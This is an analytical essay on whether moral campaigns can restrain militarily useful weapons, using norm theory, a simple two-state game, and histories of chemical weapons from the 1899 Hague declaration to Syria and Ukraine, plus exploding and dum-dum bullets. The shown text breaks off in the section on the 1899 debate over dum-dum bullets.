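# Can Moral Campaigns Alone Restrain Militarily Useful Technologies?

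## How a norm campaign could restrain a weapon

A norm campaign is an organised effort to make a weapon or technology unacceptable through moral argument, publicity and law. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, most governments present renounced shells that spread asphyxiating gas, bullets that expand in the body and, for five years, bombing from balloons. Later campaigns opposed biological and nuclear weapons, blinding lasers, landmines, cluster munitions and, most recently, autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision in each case. Campaigners who want to stop or slow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, use many of the same methods.

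Moral campaigns against weapons have had mixed results. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other, but bombers destroyed whole cities. Scholars of international relations disagree about how much of the restraint came from moral pressure.

It is hard to judge whether a moral campaign alone can restrain a useful weapon, because a norm can work by changing a state's incentives. A norm is a shared standard of what a proper state does, whether or not it is written into a treaty. A state that considers breaking one weighs two kinds of consequence. Its strategic payoffs are what it gains or loses militarily and politically by having or using the weapon, leaving aside shame and reputation. Its stigma penalty is what it loses in reputation, alliances or domestic support by breaking the norm. A government that gives up a useful weapon for fear of disgrace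 is still following its incentives, so looking only for states that acted against their own interests would miss cases where the norm worked. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, an influential account of how norms spread, point out that following a norm can often be self-interested, and that campaigners calculate carefully how to change what other players want.

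A moral campaign alone restrains a weapon if strategic incentives still favour the weapon but the norm outweighs them. If the weapon had already lost its military value, or each side feared retaliation in kind, a ban may only have formalized what states would have done anyway.

### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that a norm develops in three stages, which they call emergence, cascade and internalisation. During emergence, norm entrepreneurs, people with strong ideas about how their community ought to behave, try to persuade a first group of states to adopt the norm. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker whose experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to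 convince them that they could protect the wounded and still win.

A cascade begins when so many states have adopted a norm that others follow without much pressure from their own citizens. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and they say that nobody has a theory of why tipping occurs. Women's suffrage fits the pattern. Twenty states had granted women the vote by 1930, more than eighty years after the 1848 Seneca Falls convention in the United States, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The landmine ban spread much faster. About 60 states supported it in May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

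On this account, governments join a norm cascade because they want to look legitimate, belong and be well thought of. A state that others label a rogue loses their trust and its credibility. It may also lose standing at home, since citizens judge their government partly by what foreigners think of it.

Which states adopt a norm against a weapon matters more than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, and a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. The United States refused to join the landmine treaty, and the cascade of adoptions went ahead anyway. Margarita Petrova, who studied the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, argues that such cascades can take off because of great-power opposition as well as despite it. Many states can therefore sign a treaty quickly while those with the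 most use for the weapon stay outside it.

At the internalisation stage, people no longer debate the norm. Few governments now discuss whether medical personnel should have immunity in war. Such a norm is powerful but hard to detect, because nobody needs to mention it. Finnemore and Sikkink recommend looking for a norm in what governments say, separately from what they do. Otherwise, obedience would be both the evidence for the norm and the behaviour the norm is supposed to explain. When American officials explained at length why they had to keep mines in Korea, they showed that they recognised a standard against mines, even though they declined to meet it.

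Many norms never reach a tipping point. The temperance movement failed internationally, although many of the same people had organised the successful campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. One explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to innocent people and the chain from cause to injury is short. The political scientist Richard Price disagrees in the case of chemical weapons. He considers them no more terrible than other weapons that states accept, and concludes that their cruelty alone cannot explain the ban.

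Price gives more weight to the old prohibition on poison, with which people associated gas. Grafting means presenting a new weapon as a variety of one that people already condemn, so that campaigners don't have to build a stigma from nothing. The likeness is seldom obvious, so campaigners have to argue for it. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little progress while they called the practice "female circumcision", since many societies value male circumcision. They gained support after they renamed it and presented it as a form of violence against women. Grafting also gives a campaign's opponents a clear point of attack, because they can deny the likeness.

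### A game between two states

The life cycle describes how a norm spreads. Whether the norm then restrains a state that wants the weapon depends on how the stigma compares with the strategic benefits, which a simple game can show.

Two rival states each choose whether to keep to a restraint or break it, without knowing what the other will do. If both keep to it, each gets 0. If only one breaks it, that state gains *g* and its rival loses *l*. If both break it, each loses *d*. Any state that breaks it also loses *s* from stigma, whatever its rival does.

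If its rival shows restraint, a side gets 0 from restraint and *g* − *s* from a breach, so restraint is at least as good when *s* is at least *g*. If its rival commits a breach, the side gets −*l* from restraint and −*d* − *s* from a breach, so restraint is at least as good when *s* is at least *l* − *d*.

Suppose *g* is 4, *l* is 6 and *d* is 1. For restraint to be a state's best response, the stigma cost must be at least 4 if its rival restrains itself and at least 5 if its rival breaks the norm. A state that restrains itself gets 0 if its rival does the same and −6 if it does not. The table shows what the state would get by breaking the norm instead.

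| Stigma cost | Breaking against a restrained rival | Breaking against a rival that breaks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1 | Both break |
| 2 | 2 | −3 | Both break |
| 4.5 | −0.5 | −5.5 | Each restrains itself if it expects the other to |
| 6 | −2 | −7 | Both restrain themselves whatever the other does |

Without stigma, this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by breaking the norm although both would prefer that neither did. A stigma that lowers a violator's payoff by 2 doesn't change either state's behaviour, and it leaves both worse off, at −3 each instead of −1. A weak norm can therefore penalise the states that break it without restraining any of them.

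When the stigma *s* is 4.5, the states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint only if the other also holds back. Mutual restraint and mutual use are both stable, and which one results depends on what each state expects the other to do. If a state believes its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is the better choice when *s* is at least *pg* + (1 − *p*)(*l* − *d*), which is 5 − *p* with these numbers. At a stigma of 4.5, the state must be at least 50 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, and at 4.1 it must be at least 90 per cent sure. Verification, meaning any way for states to tell whether others are keeping an agreement, can provide that confidence. At 6, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, so neither state needs to trust the other.

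The stigma cost can differ between the two sides. Suppose it is 6 for a government that answers to voters and allies, and 2 for a rival that controls its press and has few allies. The government restrains itself in every case and the rival breaks in every case, so the government's payoff is −6 and the rival's is 2. A campaign that succeeds in only one of two rival countries can leave that country exposed, and defence officials there will use this argument against the campaign.

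Restraint can also arise in this game without a norm. Suppose the choice recurs throughout a war of uncertain length, and one breach ends restraint for good. The state that breaks restraint gains 4 once and loses 1 in every later round, so even with a stigma cost of zero it will hold back if it expects more than four further rounds. This is reciprocity, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to answer a breach in kind. From outside, it looks just like restraint out of shame. The economist Thomas Schelling acknowledged the difficulty of explaining an event that did not happen. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), he called six decades without nuclear war a "stunning achievement" and allowed in the same sentence that it might have been "stunning good fortune".

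### Four routes to restraint

A campaign can most directly restrain a weapon by increasing the stigma of using it, and some evidence suggests that voters would be less willing to support strikes with stigmatized weapons. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 about hypothetical military strikes, randomly varying the expected civilian casualties, the effectiveness of the strike and the type of weapon. Casualties had the largest effect on support, but the type of weapon mattered even when casualties and effectiveness were held constant. Respondents liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to one that would have worked better or killed fewer civilians. The survey covered only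 hypothetical strikes and one democracy, and real politics can override these preferences. When the Biden administration sent cluster munitions to Ukraine, a plurality of Democrats came to support the decision while most Republicans opposed it, which suggests that party loyalty mattered more than the type of weapon.

Campaigners can also change what governments believe about *g*, *l* and *d*. If officials come to think that they would gain 1.5 instead of 4 from a weapon, and lose 2.5 instead of 6 by facing it without using it, both thresholds fall to 1.5 and a stigma cost of 2 is enough. Dunant made this kind of argument when he said that humane treatment of the wounded was compatible with war aims. Such arguments have the best chance where governments are unsure of the facts. *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics* (Krause, 2014) lists high uncertainty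 about policy among the main ingredients of successful security campaigns, along with money, well-placed partners and the chance to reframe an issue.

Warnings that a weapon would ruin both sides raise *d*. A higher *d* does not by itself remove the temptation to be the only one who uses the weapon, but it does if each government also expects the other to retaliate. With *d* at 5, a single round of mutual use wipes out the gain of 4 from striking first.

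In an assurance game, a campaign can help without increasing the penalties for anyone by supplying a focal point, a simple line on which rivals can coordinate without detailed rules. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) reported an informal experiment in which people divided a map with an unseen opponent and would clash unless both drew the same boundary. Of the 22 people who played one side, 14 drew it along the river. The 15 players on both sides who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. A road could also have served as the boundary, but the map had several roads and only one river. In another puzzle, two people had to share a tax bill, and most players split it in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, income no longer stood out as the basis for the split, and players mostly chose equal shares.

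He applied the same reasoning to war in *Arms and Influence*, which Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and against whom, which they have no good way to answer in the middle of a war. On this view, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, with reciprocity as the penalty for breaking it, but it does not explain why armies left gas unused in the Second World War. A campaign that produces such a rule is useful, though the rule would be worth little if each side preferred to break it whatever the other did, as both do at a stigma cost of 2.

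A norm can also be so deeply held that officials never consider the weapon. The game then no longer describes the decision, because nobody works out *g*. Finnemore and Sikkink, following James March and Johan Olsen, contrast people who ask how to get what they want with people who ask what someone in their position is supposed to do. The norm can restrain even a leader who has no moral objection when the decision comes. An army that thinks a weapon dishonourable may not buy it, train with it or write plans for it, so it is not ready when a leader wants it in an emergency. Of the four routes, this one depends least on the rival's good faith. It is also the hardest to document, because officials leave few records of options they never considered.

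### The realist objection and the constructivist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and the need for security, doubt that norm campaigns matter much when the stakes are high. Kenneth Waltz, a leading realist, describes international politics as a "self-help arena", in which no higher authority protects a state that has disarmed itself. Stephen Walt, interviewed in Fletcher Security Review's *The Past, Present, and Future of Realism* (2024), said that realism leads one to expect law and norms to be of limited value in controlling the most powerful states. On this view, states give up only weapons they do not need, so campaigners take credit for bans that succeed because the weapons are unreliable or easy to replace.

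Much of the historical record supports this. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards and concluded that military value is the most important influence on whether states want a ban. The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof make the same judgement in their own lists of factors. Scharre and Lamberth also hold that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international disapproval, restrains armies in the heat of war. Schelling had made a similar point about the Geneva conventions on prisoners. Several governments in the Second World War showed little sense of moral obligation but still kept to much of the code, presumably because the enemy held prisoners too. Yet Scharre and Lamberth reject the strict realist claim that no weapon with military value can be banned. They consider it too simple, though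 they acknowledge that most successful bans concern weapons of modest effect.

Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want, reply that military utility is partly a matter of belief. Generals have to guess how a new weapon will perform, and they often guess wrong. Armies with different habits of fighting can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A stigma may influence these judgements early, when a ministry decides which weapons to fund for trials. Years later, the weapon may be of little use because it was neglected. Realists then see a state giving up a weapon it did not need, although the norm is the reason it did not need it.

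Both the realist and the constructivist positions can become impossible to disprove. A realist can explain any renunciation by treating it as proof that the state did not need the weapon, and a constructivist can explain any low estimate of a weapon's value by attributing it to a norm. Researchers can avoid this by judging the weapon's value from evidence other than the decision to renounce it, such as war plans, field trials, purchases and the conduct of states outside the norm, and by establishing whether doubts about its usefulness came before or after the stigma.

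### Three questions for every case

*Did states still value the weapon?* If soldiers had tested it and found it of little use before anyone campaigned against it, *g* was already low, and little or no stigma would have been enough to prevent its use. If military staffs kept asking for the weapon and their governments refused, there is much stronger reason to credit the norm.

When a state gives up a weapon during a norm campaign, something other than the norm may explain the decision. A better substitute may have appeared, or the enemy may have acquired the means to retaliate. Allison and colleagues cite Horowitz and Narang's finding that states seeking weapons of mass destruction lose much of their interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear weapons. Such a state might sincerely sign a ban on chemical weapons, but the ban would be weak evidence of the force of moral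 argument.

The best evidence that a norm can outweigh a military reason is restraint that survives a rise in the weapon's value, provided that fear of retaliation did not grow at the same time. At a stigma cost of 4.5, restraint is possible while the weapon's value, *g*, is 4, but collapses if *g* rises to 5. That can happen when a new technology appears, when a state is losing a war, or when a rival begins to rearm. Many bans have never been tested in this way because no state that accepted them has since had much reason to want the weapon.

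## Chemical weapons from 1899 to the present

Armies used poison gas through most of the First World War but largely held it back in the Second. Several governments have used it since, mostly against people who had little protection and no gas of their own. Comparing these wars helps separate the effect of the norm against chemical weapons from the effects of the threat of retaliation and the weapons' low military utility.

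### The Hague declaration and the First World War

In the 1899 declaration, governments promised not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Nobody had yet developed such a shell. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, a study of the chemical and nuclear taboos, argue that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it insignificant. The ban applied only to wars among the states that had joined it and lapsed if an outsider entered the fighting. The United States did not sign. Captain Alfred Mahan, one of its delegates, remarked that people had always called new weapons barbarous but armies had eventually adopted them. Watts (2015) opens *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* with that remark.

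The first gas attacks of the First World War failed. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, but the gas dispersed in the open air. In October, Germany fired 3,000 shells of a chemical irritant at British troops, without effect. The following January it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions, where the gas liquefied in the cold. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers instead opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Scharre and Lamberth report that the cloud killed or injured 6,000 French troops and that others fled in panic. The German infantry hesitated to advance into the gas, so Germany gained little from the gap in the line.

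France and Britain protested that Germany had broken international law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles and that its soldiers had used canisters. This was literally true of Ypres, but not of the shells Germany had fired earlier. Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

British troops released chlorine at Loos a few months later, and the wind blew it back into their own trenches. Both sides soon fired gas from artillery and stopped pretending to observe the declaration. By the end of the war they had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Scharre and Lamberth estimate that gas killed 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's 17 million dead. By those figures, there were more than 700 shells for each death. Gas also disabled many soldiers who survived and forced the others to fight in masks,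 so the death toll understates its military effect. But gas had little influence on the outcome of the war.

Governments did not know this in 1915. They had expected a short war and were desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports about a French gas shell may have strengthened that fear. Governments therefore expected to gain a lot if only they used gas and to lose a lot if only their enemy did. The stigma rested on a promise about a weapon nobody had seen, and it was too weak to restrain them.

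### The Geneva Protocol

Opinion about gas was divided after the war. General Amos Fries, who headed the US Chemical Warfare Service, wrote that "civilized nations should not hesitate to use" it. In the United States and Britain, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of future attacks because they wanted tariffs on foreign chemicals and money for chemical warfare departments. According to Price and Tannenwald, this publicity backfired. Opponents of gas spread the same predictions, so hardly anyone challenged the claims, and pressure for a ban grew.

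At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised governments to treat gas like any other weapon and to forbid its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban anyway. The other delegates agreed, partly because the ban seemed to repeat earlier treaties and partly because it left them free to prepare for gas warfare. The treaty did not take effect because France never ratified it, but negotiators in Geneva reused its clause on gas three years later.

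The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It did not cover stockpiling or transfer, as Lena Trabucco notes in a Hoover Institution essay. Many states declared when they ratified it that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas against them. In effect, they promised not to use gas first, and they kept stocks so they could retaliate. The United States signed the Protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. During the Senate's debate, David Reed argued that the ban would force American troops to bayonet and machine-gun enemies they could otherwise blind for an hour and disarm.

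The experts at Washington wanted to keep gas as an ordinary weapon, which is hard to reconcile with the realist expectation that states would ban it because their soldiers had no use for it. Moral campaigners can't take all the credit either, since the ban owed much to an industry's misjudged publicity and to one minister's initiative. The old declaration still mattered. Price and Tannenwald think governments would probably not have agreed on a new ban in the 1920s if they had not been able to present it as renewing an existing one.

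### Why armies held gas back in the Second World War

Every major power entered the Second World War with chemical weapons. Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. The main European enemies did not use gas against each other in battle, apart from a few incidents in Poland that may have been accidental or unauthorised. A moral objection to gas cannot explain Germany's restraint. Its government murdered people in gas chambers on an enormous scale during the Holocaust, and those victims could not retaliate.

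Price and Tannenwald find broad agreement among historians on three causes of restraint. Each side threatened to answer gas with gas, governments and the public abhorred the weapon, and armies were not ready to use it. Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered.

In May 1942 Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, warned that Britain would use gas against German cities if Germany used it against Soviet troops. Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but its experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. Fear of retaliation could therefore restrain a state even when its enemy did not have the weapon it feared.

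Price and Tannenwald object that retaliation does not explain why gas in particular went unused. Germany and Britain bombed each other's cities although each knew that the other could bomb back, and both attacked merchant shipping, so gas would have been one more horror among many. Scharre and Lamberth offer an answer that does not depend on a taboo. By 1939, governments knew from experience that gas would not dramatically change a battle's outcome, and they expected the enemy to reply with gas. A state is easier to deter from a step that promises little. In the repeated game set out earlier, if the gain from a breach falls from 4 to 1, a state holds back once it expects more than one further round, instead of more than four.

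Large stocks alone did not make armies ready for gas warfare, because commanders also needed trained crews, gas shells near the front and protective clothing for troops crossing contaminated ground. Many officers disliked a weapon that depended on the wind and burdened their supply lines. Jeffrey Legro, who compared the gas norm with two others from the same war, puts most weight on such differences in military culture. Price and Tannenwald reply that the lack of preparation itself needs an explanation. They point out that even historians who think law and morality had little direct influence on wartime decisions accept that both had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. If so, much of the norm's effect would have come before the war began. But disappointment with gas in the previous war could have caused the same neglect, and the two causes are hard to separate.

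Price and Tannenwald argue that decades of public condemnation had made the use of gas a political threshold, which leaders feared crossing more than they feared an escalation in bombing. This taboo, they argue, explains why deterrence worked for gas in particular. Evidence that leaders feared retaliation therefore does not count against the theory, but this makes the theory difficult to test on the European war.

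Churchill's interest in gas in 1944 provides some evidence on all three causes. German flying bombs had begun to hit London in June, and on 6 July he sent his chiefs of staff a minute asking them to consider gas attacks on Germany. He thought moral objections absurd, since everybody had used gas in the previous war. He noted that bombing open cities had once been forbidden and was now routine, and compared the change to fashions in the length of women's skirts. He would use gas only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year.

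Later that month, the chiefs of staff advised against using gas. They accepted that Britain could drop far more gas on Germany than Germany could drop on Britain. But they expected the German authorities to keep control of a gassed population, and were less sure that the British public would endure retaliation. Their report did not persuade Churchill, but he gave up the idea, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors" at once.

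Churchill himself cared little about the taboo, and the chiefs based their advice mainly on retaliation and military results. His mention of parsons suggests that he also expected the stigma to cause political trouble at home. Nobody knows whether that alone would have stopped him if the chiefs had supported using gas. It might not have, since Britain had earlier planned to use gas if Germany invaded, even though it would probably have been the first to do so.

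The Pacific war offers better evidence for the taboo. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been extremely effective against Japanese soldiers in tunnels and caves, and that the United States had no reason to fear retaliation in kind. American forces still did not use it. President Roosevelt had promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first, although it had not ratified the Protocol. The example is imperfect, however, because Japan had chemical weapons and could have retaliated by using them more heavily against America's Chinese allies. American planners also considered using gas in the invasion of Japan, but the war ended before the invasion was needed.

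Japan used gas, in small amounts according to Scharre and Lamberth, against China, which had no chemical weapons. Its army was evidently willing to use gas and prepared enough to do so. Japan did not use gas on any comparable scale against American or British forces, which could have retaliated in kind. Fear of retaliation explains this difference more easily than a general taboo or a general lack of preparation. In other wars since the Geneva Protocol, the main users of gas also chose opponents who could not retaliate in kind, at least at the start.

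| User and period | Target | Could the target reply with gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1935–36 | Ethiopian forces and civilians | No |
| Japan, 1937–45 | Chinese forces and civilians | No |
| Egypt, 1960s | Royalist side in Yemen's civil war | No |
| Iraq, 1980s | Iranian forces and Kurdish civilians | Iran could not at first |
| Syria, 2010s | Rebel-held areas | Not on a comparable scale |

Price and Tannenwald also attribute the pattern to the norm's origins. It developed as a rule among states that considered themselves civilised, and it protected outsiders less. Italy defended its war in Ethiopia by claiming that Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Weak victims could not retaliate and often could not count on much sympathy from powerful governments, so gassing them carried little strategic risk or stigma.

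### Iraq and the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, despite having joined the Geneva Protocol. Scharre and Lamberth say both sides used it, though Iraq's use is much better documented. Gas was valuable to Iraq because Iran launched large infantry attacks with troops who were often poorly protected. In 1988, Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians.

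Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of its war with Iran. Its leaders then said they supported the general prohibition but claimed a right to defend their country. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said that views differed and told his questioners that they lived on "a civilized continent". Price and Tannenwald compare these excuses with the arguments of 1915 and the 1920s, when Germany and Senator Reed openly disputed that gas was inhumane. Nobody in Iraq's government made that argument. The taboo had become a stronger standard for public argument, but it did not protect Iranian soldiers. Many governments feared an Iranian victory more than they objected to gas, and the penalties for Iraq were light.

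In 1991 Iraq still had chemical weapons, but it did not use them against the American-led coalition that drove it out of Kuwait. Coalition troops had protective equipment, and their governments had threatened severe retaliation. There is no sign that Iraq's leaders had come to object to chemical weapons on moral grounds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It prohibits states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring chemical weapons, as well as using them. Each member must declare its stocks and production sites. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations and monitors the destruction of weapons. It also inspects civilian chemical plants, because many weapon ingredients have peaceful uses. A member can demand a short-notice inspection on another member's territory, though none has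 done so.

CSIS's *Do weapons prohibitions work?* notes that the Geneva Protocol did not lead to the destruction of any stockpiles. Under the Convention, members had destroyed 99 per cent of declared stocks by 2022, and the United States destroyed its last stocks in 2023. Inspections gave each government some assurance that its rivals were disarming too, which matters in an assurance game. Inspections could not guarantee this, because inspectors start from what a state has declared. The two states with the largest stocks, the United States and Russia, also had nuclear weapons, so neither gave up its main deterrent. Several Arab states initially refused to join while Israel kept a nuclear arsenal. Price and Tannenwald observe that these governments defended their right to possess chemical weapons but did not argue that using them was acceptable.

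### Syria after 2013

In August 2013 a nerve agent attack on suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, pointed out that the attack moved the United States and other governments towards action, which more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not done. Syria joined the Convention within weeks, under threat of American air strikes and pressure from its ally Russia, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In a separate article, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility and so treated gas as unacceptable.

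Later events support only part of this argument. The Syrian government kept using gas while denying it. Investigators from the OPCW found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, three years after Syria had joined the Convention. The attack injured 35 people and affected dozens more. The investigators published this finding in January 2026, after Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen. The stigma, backed by the threat of force, had led Assad to give up most of his arsenal, but his government was fighting for survival against people without protection and still valued gas enough to use it.

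Syria had also hidden part of its programme. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), 19 of the 26 problems inspectors had found in Syria's declarations since 2014 were still unresolved in March 2026. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them in the previous year. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had left the base a month earlier and had reportedly been scrapped.

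The new Syrian government has otherwise cooperated. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November. Shame and inspections were not enough to open the remaining sites without a change of government.

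### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it or other riot-control agents as a method of warfare. The OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had independently found the tear gas CS in a grenade and a soil sample from a Ukrainian trench. A second OPCW (2025) report found CS or related compounds in every grenade investigators collected from an observation post and a resting position. By March 2026, OPCW teams had made three visits and confirmed CS on the battlefield several times.

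The OPCW has not said who used the gas. Its members have given it a standing mandate to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks only in Syria, so Ukraine conducted its own investigation, with technical help from the OPCW. Ukraine concluded that a Russian drone dropped a CS grenade on a border-guard post in the Dnipropetrovsk region on 20 September 2024. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that the OPCW judged the investigators' handling of evidence consistent with its own standards. In late November 2026, the European Union and 34 national governments urged Russia to stop using tear gas on the battlefield.

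Russia denies the charge. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy said the Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia has also accused Ukraine of keeping smoke grenades that contain chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In May 2024, the United States officially determined that Russia had used both chloropicrin and riot-control agents, according to FDD (2024), an American think tank. The OPCW's published findings from Ukraine confirm CS but not chloropicrin.

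The scale of use is also uncertain. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases, according to UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026), but the OPCW has not confirmed that figure. If Ukraine's account is broadly right, the norm has failed to prevent routine use of the mildest chemical weapons.

Drones may have helped make tear gas more useful. The French grenades of 1914 failed because the gas dispersed in the open. Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session* reports that Ukraine told the OPCW drones now deliver toxic chemicals into trenches and other confined positions. Tear gas rarely kills, but it can drive soldiers out of cover and expose them to other weapons. Its users can also hope that governments will punish them less harshly than they would for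 a nerve gas attack.

### Gas against protected troops, and what is left for the norm

Modern masks and suits greatly reduce casualties from gas but tire soldiers and slow them down. An attacker must protect its own troops, wait for suitable weather and often cross the ground it has contaminated. Against an alert and well-equipped army, explosives usually achieve the same result with fewer complications. Price and Tannenwald agree that gas is unusually easy to defend against, but they deny that this explains the ban, because military staffs have often judged gas useful. Both points can be true, since gas is worth much more against guerrillas in caves, infantry without masks or civilians in a besieged town.

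A state fighting such opponents has more to gain from gas and less to fear from retaliation, so its restraint is better evidence for the norm. Price and Tannenwald list several examples, including the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. But American troops used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam, and CSIS counts that war among those in which armies used chemical weapons. Some of the weaker sides also had powerful allies, whose reaction mattered. Still, the United States did not use lethal gas in Vietnam, even though it had large stocks and faced enemies in tunnels. Neither fear of retaliation in kind nor low utility fully explains this restraint.

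The norm probably made the difference in such wars, where defeat did not threaten the state's survival and the government cared about opinion at home and among its allies. Between the main European enemies of the Second World War, fear of retaliation and doubts about the usefulness of gas would probably have been enough by 1944 to prevent its use even without the norm. The norm contributed indirectly there, by helping to keep armies from making gas a normal part of how they fought. Price and Tannenwald think that without the stigma, gas might well have become a standard weapon. That is hard to prove, but aerial bombing, which governments had restricted at the same conference in 1899, did become one.

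## Expanding bullets and bombing from the air

Scharre and Lamberth point out that of the three weapons governments restricted at The Hague in 1899, only the expanding bullet has mostly stayed off the battlefield. Aircraft were bombing cities by 1914. The same conference banned both expanding bullets and bombing from the air, so the moral climate of the time cannot explain why only the bullet ban lasted.

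### The St Petersburg Declaration

The ban on expanding bullets built on an older ban on exploding ones. In 1863 Russian engineers developed a bullet that exploded when it hit an ammunition wagon, and by 1867 they had a version that exploded on contact with soft tissue. The Russian army at first issued only ten of these bullets to each soldier, but the government feared that soldiers in battle would fire them at people and horses. In 1868 Tsar Alexander II proposed an international ban, and delegates met in St Petersburg that autumn.

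Russia wanted to keep using the bullets against wagons. One option was to ban only those that exploded on soft targets, and another was to issue them to selected troops who would fire only at permitted targets. Soldiers could hardly have kept to either rule in battle. The delegates instead renounced all explosive or incendiary projectiles under 400 grams, a weight that separated bullets from artillery shells. An army could obey this rule simply by not issuing the bullets.

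The declaration also stated that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that weapons that "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" go beyond this aim. But the ban applied only to wars among the states that joined, eventually nineteen. Britain insisted on this limit, which left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonies. Its army was smaller than those of the other great powers, and British officials disliked any restriction on the technology that made up the difference. Watts notes a suspicion that Russia had a strategic motive of its own, to avoid an arms race it could not afford.

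The states that joined the ban gave up little, because no army depended on explosive bullets. Major General John Ardagh, who represented the British army at The Hague in 1899, thought this was why the ban had lasted. Armies later fielded small exploding rounds to use against light vehicles, and governments disagree about whether international law forbids firing them at people.

### Britain's case for the dum-dum

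In the 1890s European armies adopted smokeless powder and small bullets encased in hard metal. According to the historian Maartje Abbenhuis (2026), in *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, these bullets seemed to make cleaner wounds and to make a more "humanitarian" kind of war possible. British veterans of the Chitral campaign of 1895, on India's north-west frontier, complained that the new bullets did not stop determined attackers. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a version with soft lead exposed at the tip, so that the bullet flattened inside the body and tore a larger wound. British troops used expanding bullets in India and Sudan, and reports of the injuries caused an outcry.

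Opponents of the dum-dum bullet could build their case on the St Petersburg Declaration's existing ban on explosive bullets. When members of Parliament questioned the dum-dum in 1898, the government replied that the bullet contained no explosive and was therefore legal. It had more trouble answering the charge that the bullet violated the declaration's spirit.

At The Hague, Ardagh argued that a "civilized" soldier would lie down when hit and wait for a stretcher, while a "fanatical barbarian" would keep charging and might cut off your head. Arthur Raffalovich, a Russian delegate, called such ideas contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age.

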